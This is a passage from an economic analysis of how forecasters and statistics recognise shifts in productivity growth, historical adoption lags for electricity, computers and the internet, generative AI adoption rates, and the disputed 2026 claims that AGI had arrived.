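The forecasters raised their estimate to 2.5 percent just as the boom was ending, and had cut it to 1.3 percent by the time growth may have been picking up again. Kishor concludes that they follow the recent past closely and miss the turning points. This fits the rule, since someone who averages past growth will be most optimistic at the end of a good period. Their estimate of 1.5 percent in the 1990s was defensible, and even optimistic, because the figures available in February 1997 put growth over the previous ten years at 0.7 percent a year.

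The recent rise in forecasts also fits the rule. The median forecast of productivity growth in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) is 1.8 percent, up from 1.6 a year earlier. Economists at the Kansas City Fed estimate that output per hour grew about 2.5 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025. Three years at that pace would raise the rule's estimate from 1.3 percent to about 1.7.

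Williams said in Reykjavik that the close match since 2004 was a true test of the model, because he and his colleagues had built it before those surveys took place. The match is good evidence that forecasters behave as if they were averaging past growth. But it doesn't show that averaging is the best they could do, since a forecaster who followed the rule would have missed the same turning points.

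Official forecasts for the 2020s are further apart than the survey suggests. The American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics* compares the administration's 2026 budget, which assumes productivity growth of 2.9 percent a year for ten years, with the CBO's forecast of 1.4 percent. The gap is as large as the slowdown of the 1970s. The CBO's figure is lower even though the CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth. The CBO has also erred in both directions. According to an article quoted by Human Progress, it overestimated productivity growth throughout the 2010s and has been "consistently glum" in the 2020s.

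Under the rule, this disagreement could last more than ten years. If the administration is right and growth is 2.9 percent every year, a forecaster who starts from an estimate of 1.4 percent and uses the benchmark fraction will still put the trend at about 2.5 percent after ten years.

### What slow recognition does to the economy

Slow recognition probably also changes how the economy behaves. In a standard economic model, a lasting rise in productivity growth would cause a slump if everyone recognised it at once. People would expect to be richer later, so they would spend more and work less now. Interest rates would rise, and firms would cut investment.

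Actual periods of fast productivity growth have not followed that pattern. When Edge and colleagues instead had people in their model learn by the updating rule, the same rise produced a long boom in hiring and investment, while long-term interest rates rose only gradually. People thought the faster growth was temporary, so they saw little reason to change their long-term plans. In 2026 Williams extended this explanation to inflation. Faster productivity growth lowers firms' costs, which holds inflation down for years if people are slow to recognise the faster growth. If they recognise it immediately, the effect on inflation is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

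These results depend on the models, and other models give different timing for interest rates. But the results suggest that the combination of fast growth and low inflation that Greenspan was trying to explain in 1996 may have arisen partly because few people agreed with him.

### Official trends that change decades later

Estimates of past trends also keep changing. The CBO estimates how fast total factor productivity would have grown each year if the economy had run at normal capacity. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) collects the CBO's successive estimates for four years.

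| Year | Earliest estimate, percent | After the CBO's 2021 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.3 | 2.6 to 2.7 |
| 2000 | 1.3 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| 2008 | 1.2 | −0.4 to −0.6 |
| 2010 | 1.2 | About 3.0 |

New data explain little of the change in the CBO's estimate for 2010, because the published figure for actual growth that year stayed close to 3 percent. The CBO first treated most of that growth as a temporary rebound from the recession, but in 2021 it attributed nearly all of it to growth in the economy's capacity. An estimate that jumps by about 3.5 percentage points between 2008 and 2010 is hardly a trend, and a historian who used it to date a technology's effect could reach a different answer depending on when the estimate was published.

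Goto and colleagues then built their own model to find out why estimates of the trend change. They combined five successive releases of each year's productivity figure, because later releases correct earlier ones. The typical revision to a year's growth in output per hour, from the first release to the latest, is about 60 percent as large as the typical yearly swing.

Waiting for more years of data turned out to reduce uncertainty about trend productivity growth more than improving the data on past years. When an economist estimates next year's trend growth in output per hour, the margin of error narrows by about 18 percent once that year's figure has been published and fully revised, and by about half after twelve years of further data. For total factor productivity, the reductions are 12 and 40 percent. Economists would therefore remain unsure of the trend for years even if statistical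 offices published perfect figures the next day.

Their model also caught shifts in the trend a few years late and sometimes signalled changes that had not happened. Its first estimates showed a drop in the trend of total factor productivity around each of the recessions of 2001, 2008–2009 and 2020, but these drops disappeared in later estimates. The estimates mostly settle after about five years, so the model can't explain why the CBO changed its mind about 1999 more than twenty years later.

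### Faster indicators

One way to recognise a change sooner is to look at more than one series. James Kahn and Robert Rich developed a model that combines productivity data with wages and consumer spending per hour worked, because both tend to follow productivity over the long run. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which they wrote with Alexander Cline, applies the model to recent data. The model assumes that trend productivity growth has only two possible rates, which they estimate at 1.3 and 3.0 percent, and calculates the probability that the economy is in the faster state.

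A simplified calculation shows why adding wages and consumption to productivity speeds up recognition. It assumes yearly noise of 1.5 points and an observer who initially gives the faster state a 5 percent chance. A year of 3 percent productivity growth is 1.9 times as likely in the faster state as in the slower one, so the odds of the faster state rise by that factor. After four such years its probability is 41 percent, and it passes one half in the fifth. If wages and consumption were each an equally strong, independent signal, the odds would grow almost sevenfold each year, and the probability would reach 71 percent after two years. In reality the three series overlap, so the gain is smaller.

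Kahn and Rich tested the model on the data available at the time. Its estimated probability of the speed-up that they date to 1997 had risen clearly by 1998, and by 1999 it was almost as high as it is now. The model detected the 2005 slowdown by 2007. That is a good record, but in the 1990s its users would have been only about a year ahead of the professional forecasters, who raised their estimates in early 2000. The 2005 slowdown is also the fairer test, because Kahn and Rich published the method after the 1990s boom, when the earlier shift was already well known.

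The model has given false alarms, mainly around turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession. In 2021 the extreme swings of the pandemic caused it to indicate a higher trend, but the signal had faded by 2022. Data revisions can also change the results. The model still indicated slow growth in August 2024, but by November, after statisticians had revised the national accounts back to 2018, the estimated probability of fast growth was 41 percent. The model also has only two growth states, slow and fast, so if AI raised trend growth to 5 percent, the results would show only that growth was probably fast.

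The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a similar model to show how unsure an observer would have been in the 1990s. With data only up to 1997, the estimated probability of fast growth was rising but still far from 100 percent, even with revised figures that nobody had at the time. The estimate also depends on the measure of productivity. At the end of 2025, it was 57 percent using labour productivity and 21 percent using total factor productivity.

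A cruder signal is a year in which output grows much faster than employment. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. A gap that common is weak evidence that the trend has changed. Early estimates can also disagree, even after the year has ended. The same article put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent, while Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at 2.7 percent.

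Industry data help to show where growth comes from, but they are not available any sooner. The Kansas City Fed's February 2026 article used industry figures that ended in mid-2025. Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller found that a fairly small group of industries accounted for most of the pickup since 2022. Industries where more firms used AI had grown faster, and AI use accounted for about 19 percent of the differences in growth between industries. But it accounted for less than 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry had added to the national pickup. Two months later the IMF (2026), with access to much the same data, described recent American productivity growth as "broad-based". The two institutions therefore disagreed on whether the gains were widespread, which is one of the main questions industry data are supposed to settle.

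Surveys of firms are quicker, since managers can report a change before statisticians have measured it. According to BMO, nearly 750 executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed in March 2026 generally reported gains from AI, though the gains varied by sector. But Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reported that by June Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, was saying that companies "haven't seen the productivity yet". The two groups of firms may have differed, or executives may be more optimistic in a questionnaire than when talking to a central banker.

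Firms often reported real gains from a new technology long before national productivity growth rose. Crocker's manufacturers had seen gains from electric motors by 1901, about eighteen years before productivity surged in American factories. In 1984 members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee heard impressive stories about firms' use of electronics, but productivity growth did not accelerate for another decade. Anyone who had treated such reports as evidence about national productivity would have announced an acceleration far too early both times. The lag may be long for AI as well. In Fortune (2026), a St. Louis Fed economist estimates that technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread and says that a lag of three to five years for AI "would be a huge change".

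Share prices are the quickest indicator of a change. The Nasdaq index began its steep rise in about 1995, when productivity growth sped up, four or five years before professional forecasters recognised it. The index was a much worse guide to the end of the boom, because it crashed while productivity was still growing fast. Output per hour grew by nearly 5 percent in 2002, one of the boom's best years.

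Bond yields gave little warning of faster productivity growth in the 1990s, although in theory they should be more reliable, because investors who expect faster growth will demand higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. The US Treasury first sold inflation-protected bonds in 1997, and their yields rose only gradually over the next few years, probably because investors were as slow as everyone else to recognise the change. Kishor found that before 2010 forecasters who expected faster productivity growth tended to expect lower real interest rates, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Since 2011 the two expectations have moved together. Because this relationship has reversed, bond yields can't yet be used to date a change in productivity growth.

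## Do three cases support a rule that would apply to AI?

Economists often turn to history to explain why AI has not yet transformed the economy. DeLong (2025), in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (MAMLM is DeLong's abbreviation for advanced machine-learning models), expected AI's effects to be slow and uneven if the past is any guide. The IMF (2025) attributed such delays to the time needed for large reorganisations, such as moving workers into factories for steam and revamping production lines for electricity. The Economist's *The AI boom* drew much the same lesson from electricity and computing.

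The three cases give some support to the lesson that new technologies take time to affect productivity, but the length of the delay varies. From first sale to a clear effect on productivity, electricity took about 37 years (1882 to 1919) and computers about 44 (1951 to 1995). The internet took 15 years at most, if it had a separate effect at all. The cases are also not fully independent, since the internet ran on computers and computers ran on electricity, and most of the evidence comes from one country.

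### Technologies that fell short

We remember electricity, computers and the internet because they succeeded, so people who were enthusiastic about them too early look right in hindsight. To judge whether a prediction is premature or wrong, we also need to study technologies that people announced just as confidently but that disappointed.

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Some historians think Strauss was talking about fusion, but the public took it as a promise about ordinary reactors. In the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had only about 100, which supplied a fifth of its electricity. Cheap uranium could not make power nearly free, because most of the cost was in building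 the reactors, and that cost rose. Nuclear power became a useful industry, but the prediction that its electricity would be too cheap to meter was mistaken rather than premature.

Hydrogen cars did worse. In January 2003 President George W. Bush said that a child born that day might have a hydrogen-powered first car. By 2019, when such a child could drive, several thousand of the more than 250 million vehicles in the United States were hydrogen cars, nearly all of them in California. Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, who defend the idea of general-purpose technologies, cite hydrogen fuel cells as a technology that had much of the potential to become one but that engineers could not make efficient enough to spread.

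Fifth-generation mobile networks (5G) have been on sale since 2019 but are still awaited in this sense. In *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) asked whether 5G might become a general-purpose technology, and noted that its promoters marketed it as a transformation, not just a better version of 4G. They looked for clues in five technologies that had already had large effects, which is the same selection problem, but warned that 5G need not follow the same sequence.

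Solar power shows how hard it is to tell a failure from a slow success. Bell Labs made its silicon solar cell in 1954, the year of Strauss's speech. In 1980 nuclear power supplied about 11 percent of American electricity and solar power almost none, so a sensible observer would have called nuclear a success and solar a disappointment. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimate in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that countries took up solar power an average of 56 years after its invention. Solar power is now the world's fastest-growing source of electricity.

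An example with invented numbers shows how counting failures changes the odds that a technology with no effect yet is merely early. Suppose people announce ten technologies as transformative, and four of them eventually are. One shows its effect within 15 years, two more within 30, and the last within 50. Each technology starts with a 40 percent chance of success. After 15 years, three of the nine that have had no effect will still succeed, or 33 percent. After 30 years, it is one of seven, or 14 percent. Someone who had heard only of the four successes would be certain throughout that any technology with no effect yet was merely early.

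AI is in a better position than hydrogen cars were because it is already cheap to use and has many users. That rules out the most common way to fail, but we can't conclude from it that wide use will raise output by much.

### Is "general-purpose technology" a useful class?

A rule about general-purpose technologies is useful only if we can identify those technologies before we know how they turn out. In the first abstract of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) called generative AI a general-purpose technology because people used it in a wide range of jobs and tasks. Their later abstracts omit that sentence. Wide use is only one of the usual criteria, and a survey of users cannot show whether the technology prompts inventions in other industries.

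Alexander Field, who argued that the 1930s were the century's most technologically progressive decade, doubts that economic history needs the category of general-purpose technologies. The cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tip pen has many purposes and hardly any effect, so generality is a poor guide to importance. Field also asked whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to form a class, and complained that some theorists got the history wrong, since in his view commercial electric power depended on the steam turbine, not the dynamo. If he is right, the claim that "general-purpose technologies take decades" groups together things that have little in common besides the name.

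In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argued that histories of technology pay too much attention to when things were new and too little to when people used them. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, though we associate it with the earlier date. He also wanted historians to compare a technology with the next best alternative. By that test, a railway's value is what it saved over canals and carts, which is much less than the value of everything it carried.

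David and Wright, who use the concept themselves, thought it might be "getting out of hand". Lipsey and his co-authors had applied it to waterwheels, railways, lasers and the internet, along with ways of organising work such as mass production, and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg had proposed chemical engineering. David and Wright doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions. They preferred to treat some of them as belonging to a larger one, so that the moving assembly line and automated materials handling count as part of electrification.

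Lipsey and his co-authors replied that most useful categories have blurred edges. Economists talk about monopoly and competition although real industries fall everywhere between the two. They added that the felt-tip pen fails their test because it has close substitutes, and that they never claimed single-purpose inventions could not matter as much. The reply about substitutes is not very strong, because electricity had one too. Cave and colleagues point out that gas competed with it for the household market in the 1930s.

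Another part of their defence matters more for AI. They say that only the first generation of economic models made a slump followed by a surge inevitable, and that economists designed those models to produce that result. Later models allow a general-purpose technology to raise growth without either. So the theory does not require a delay, and any rule that predicts one has to rest on the cases.

Tests on patents have not settled which technologies count as general-purpose technologies (GPTs) either. Moser and Nicholas (2004) used patent citations and concluded that electricity did not qualify. Petralia's *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) examined patents from the period and concluded that it did. Electrical and electronic inventions grew from about 1 percent of American patents in 1850 to nearly 10 percent in 1930. Researchers have disagreed about electricity a century later, so they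 are unlikely to settle the question for AI within a few years. Even if AI qualified, economic gains would not be guaranteed, as Ristuccia and Solomou found for electric power.

### How long countries take to adopt a technology

A larger sample would help, and economists have built one for adoption, though not for productivity. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after invention, with a median of 35. The version published in 2010 puts the average at 45.

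Comin and Hobijn could not look up when each country began using a technology, so they inferred the date from the curve of its use, which rises steeply soon after adoption and flattens later. By this method, the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina adopted them in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their results because the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

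Comin and Hobijn's most relevant finding is that adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries. A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, but they say it obviously cannot go on forever.

Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy, and found an average lag of 41 years. They also fitted a trend:

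natural logarithm of the lag in years = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

The last column below applies that formula to some of their technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention in the study | Average lag, years | Lag the trend implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 18 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 14 |
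| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 13 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 10 |

For a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the trend implies about 8 years to spread. If we date AI from 1956, when researchers first met under that name, it implies 17. But the table shows that the trend is a poor guide to any single technology. The study dates personal computers and electric cars to the same year, yet one took more than twice as long as the other to spread. The date for electric cars is also debatable, since Americans were driving them in 1900.

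The digital technologies at the bottom of the table seem the best comparison for AI, although the 4G figure counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Productivity growth also stayed slow in the 2010s while 4G spread, so fast adoption need not bring a fast payoff. The sample has the same selection problem as before, because it includes only major technologies that both rich and poor countries adopted widely and leaves out others, such as hydrogen cars.

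The date a technology arrives in a country is also a poor guide to how much people there use it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them.

### Generative AI beside the computer and the internet

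Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. The best evidence is a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64 by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They copied the wording of questions the government began asking about computers in 1984, so the answers are fairly comparable.

The February 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues, reported that 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. In 1984, three years after IBM released its personal computer, 25 percent used a computer at work. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent for generative AI and 5 percent for computers. That version concluded that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the computer had. The journal version says it spread faster, and raises the estimate of overall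 use in late 2024 from just under 40 percent of adults to 45 percent.

Use has kept growing. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), the St. Louis Fed's copy of the survey series, shows it passing half of adults in the second quarter of 2025 and reaching 61.8 percent a year later. The internet needed about seven years from 1995 to reach 60 percent. At work the figure was 45 percent in May 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

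These comparisons depend on the starting dates. Counting from 1977, when several popular home computers went on sale, would make computer adoption look slower. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to an earlier language model, would do the same for generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The 1984 question covered any computer, including terminals connected to mainframes that firms had owned for years, so it probably overstates adoption of the personal computer.

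Price is a bigger difficulty. Computers were expensive in 1984, so an employer who bought one probably expected it to be worth the money. A worker can try a chatbot for free. Equal adoption rates therefore do not imply equal benefits, as Bick and colleagues themselves point out.

Firms seem to be moving more slowly than their employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, when about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for work. OECD (2026) reports a similar share of firms across its member countries, 20.2 percent in 2025, up from 8.7 percent in 2023. Part of the gap between firms and workers exists because most firms are small, while most workers are in larger ones. Some of it is probably people using chatbots without any action by their employer, the kind of use least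 likely to come with complementary investment.

Most people who use AI use it lightly. Only a quarter of users use it every day, according to the summary in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use it, but there is no single task for which more than 70 percent do. Among people who use it at work, weekly hours of use have been flat since late 2024.

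They give a formula that shows why depth matters. The gain to the whole economy is the sum, over all tasks, of

the task's share of all work × the share of workers who use AI for it × the gain in productivity for those who do

If a task makes up 10 percent of all work, 40 percent of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes those users 25 percent more productive, the economy gains 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 1 percent. Doubling either the number of users or the gain per user would double that, so a better model can increase the gain even if nobody new adopts AI.

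### Why AI might be quicker, and what could hold it up

One argument for a shorter lag is that people already own the equipment they need to use AI. A factory owner in 1900 needed motors, wiring and often a new building to use electricity, while an office today can reach AI through its existing computers and internet connection. Users also get improvements without a new purchase. A firm that wanted a better computer in 1990 had to replace the old one, but chatbot users get a better model when the company running the chatbot switches to it.

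AI may also be able to do more of its own complementary investment than any earlier technology could. An electric motor could not redraw a factory's floor plan, but AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and teach staff to follow them. If the need for this kind of work was the main cause of the earlier delays, the delay for AI could be much shorter.

Some evidence suggests that once people start using generative AI, their use spreads to more tasks by itself. Bick and colleagues found that workers with more experience of it use it for more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs include tasks well suited to it are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that workers learn the tool once and then find new uses with little effort. But keen users may differ from other people, in which case the rest will not follow them so easily.

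But some complementary changes require more than writing things down. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers predicted from their tasks, and Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy and compliance rules may be part of the reason. Someone also has to decide who is responsible when the system makes a mistake. Rapid improvement can be a problem too. Cave and colleagues describe the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's argument that new versions of a technology can follow one another so quickly that nobody finishes building applications for any of them. A firm that spends a year redesigning its work around one model may have to start again.

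The most serious objection is that speeding up one stage of a job does not speed up the others. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 20 for reading and forming hypotheses, 60 for experiments and 20 for writing up. If AI makes the first and last stages five times as fast, the project takes 68 days. Even if AI made them instantaneous, the project would take 60. The formula above leaves this out because it adds up gains on separate tasks as if no task depended on another being finished.

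AI can still help when testing is the bottleneck, if it improves the choice of what to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year, and AI raises the number of ideas its researchers have each year from 55 to 110. The laboratory still runs 50 tests, and its backlog grows by 60 ideas a year instead of 5. But if AI also helps the researchers choose, so that 10 of the 50 ideas work instead of 5, the laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same equipment.

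The bottleneck will be much tighter in some fields than in others. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof quickly, but researchers running a drug trial have to follow patients for years. I therefore expect AI to bring benefits early in software and much later in medicine, so a single estimate of the lag for AI as a whole may not be very meaningful.

Research affects how long the gains last as well as when they start. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare technologies like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only while people are adopting them, with those whose effect lasts longer because they lead to further inventions. A light bulb that raised output by 10 percent over ten years would add about a percentage point a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterward. They regard AI's effect on innovation as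 a crucial open question.

### Length, direction and cause

The three cases are a weak guide to how long AI's lag will be. Even on the generous assumption that each technology's lag is an independent draw from the same pool, AI's lag would have a one in four chance of being shorter than all three and a one in four chance of being longer. It would have only an even chance of falling between the internet's lag and the computer's. Adoption has been getting faster, so the chance of a shorter lag is probably higher than one in four, but the three cases don't show how much higher.

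The analogy has had one real test. Paul David argued in 1990 that computers would pay off after a long transition, as electric motors had, and productivity growth picked up about five years later. David and Wright repeated the comparison during the boom in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), and in the 2003 version they saw signs of a further phase of fast growth from information technology. They regarded the surge of the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, but the computer surge ended in about 2004. The comparison predicted a payoff but was a poor guide to how long it would last.

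The cases are more useful as a guide to the order of events. In all three, national productivity sped up only after use had become common. That is partly arithmetic, as Daniel Sichel's calculation for computers showed, and the same arithmetic applies to AI. So there must be some lag for AI, but it need not last decades.

The three cases help least in explaining what caused the earlier delays, because they are too few to separate the many possible causes. Old buildings, high prices, immature machines, missing skills and poor statistics all have some support as explanations, and the American surge of the 1920s also coincided with higher labour costs and heavy investment. The forecast for AI depends on which of these mattered. If old buildings and equipment were the main obstacle, AI should take effect much faster, because it needs few new buildings and little new equipment at the point of use.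 If the main obstacle was getting people to reorganise their work, AI may be only somewhat faster. If poor statistics hid much of the effect, part of AI's contribution could already exist unmeasured.

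## How do claims that AI has crossed a threshold compare with past claims?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Both men were dating a change to the present, as the committee of 1964 did when it announced the cybernation revolution, but it is much less clear what change they meant.

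### What the executives claimed

Brockman's argument was more tentative than that closing line. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought that people looking back in a couple of years would say AGI was created "about this time" and that it "might be about this model". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

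*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press account in which reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that contracts no longer depended on the term, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once did, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman had not settled on one model as the threshold for AGI in an interview recorded before the launch (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). According to a Chinese summary of the interview, 卜's *OpenAI总裁*, he expected most people to place the threshold at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one.

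Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's statement as a historical claim and not a measurement. The first smartphone could not do most of what phones do now, but it began the smartphone era. This is a fair reading, and historians do date eras this way, but they use later evidence and a stated rule, such as Jovanovic and Rousseau's 1 percent threshold. Brockman had neither, so his claim is partly a forecast of what people will think in 2028.

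Huang's post offered less evidence. It named Astra, mentioned the roughly 100,000 Nvidia systems on which OpenAI had trained it, and added, "AGI has arrived." Eleven days earlier, Huang had told investors that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", then called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". Huang said the important thing was that AI was doing useful work at a profit and that more computing power would bring more profit. Duprey (2026) quotes both statements in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* and puts Nvidia's revenue for the quarter at $96 billion, about double the year before.

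The September post was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* dates the first to March, when Huang cited the success of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. If that first claim was correct, AGI did not arrive with Astra.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, was near the threshold, according to another Chinese report, 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. By early September he had told a different podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. The remarks are compatible, since a person can think a threshold is both close and poorly defined, but they leave no settled company position to check.

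### Which definition?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compares the launch with that definition. OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

The charter's wording is more precise but still leaves much open. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The word "most" is also ambiguous. In a hypothetical economy with ten kinds of work, an AI system might outperform people at six that together account for only 30 percent of wages. The system would meet the definition if "most" refers to the number of kinds of work, but not if it refers to their share of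 wages.

More than a year before Astra, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They wrote that the charter's definition describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system. In their example, whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, and we should not. So nobody could establish in a laboratory that a system meets the definition, however capable it is.

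The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed the September statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026). It concluded that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

Many tests had been proposed, but none was generally accepted. They range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage in which a machine must succeed at eight of ten very different tasks. Nils Nilsson's employment test comes closest to the charter because it requires a machine to be able to do the jobs that people are paid for. For the imitation game, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It noted that nobody had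 directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

The available results were often very high. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

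It scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Both figures are correct. A person would certainly keep their reasoning between steps, which is a reason to prefer the higher one, but only the standard set-up treats every company's model alike.

OpenAI reported scores between 41 and 73 percent on four tests of agents. Without human scores on the same tasks, even higher scores would be weak evidence that AI meets the charter's definition, which requires it to outperform people.

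The foundation itself said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. He expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports a stronger objection from independent evaluators, who think heavy prompt optimisation raised Astra's record scores.

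None of this casts doubt on Astra's abilities in general. Fried reports that in a demonstration it formatted a legal contract and built a three-dimensional game while searching for food and booking a tennis court, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI has also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society noted that the proposed solution bears on what OpenAI can do but doesn't count towards the claim that Astra is AGI, because Astra did not find it.

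### What the economic figures show

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, reviewed the evidence on AI's economic effects. They found that the effects on jobs so far appear small and somewhat mixed, and that the effects on national productivity growth also appear small. They found some evidence of effects on workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

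American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that came before generative AI spread. The timing supports them, because the pickup that the Kansas City Fed measured began in late 2022, when OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT and few firms could have reorganised their work around it. AI may still have contributed to later growth.

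The effects of building AI are much easier to find than the effects of using it. Investment in data centres has risen sharply, and the prices of memory chips and other inputs have climbed enough to raise headline inflation. The companies that make the models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. The dip in the productivity J-curve cannot hide any of this, because statisticians count data centres and chips as investment, but it could hide the hours that staff spend learning to use AI and redesigning their work around it.

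Carollo and colleagues thought AI would probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and they listed it as a general-purpose technology. Their paper is preliminary and does not represent the Federal Reserve's views. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, about three months before Astra came out, so the paper is good evidence about the economy when Brockman spoke but can't show how Astra will affect it.

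Some economists read the same period more favourably. Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, estimates that productivity growth was high in 2025. But a high national growth rate does not show what caused it, so Carollo and colleagues could still be right about the cause. The Kansas City Fed found a link between AI use and growth across industries, but the industries that use AI most may have been growing faster before they had it.

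Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, has been cautious about when AI will raise productivity. On 19 November 2026, he told a conference of the Brazilian central bank that the AI boom was raising demand and inflation now, while productivity gains that could ease prices would come only "in the future". Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, notes that he gave no timeline. EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026) reports that, in a separate speech, he called both the timing and the scale of the gains uncertain.

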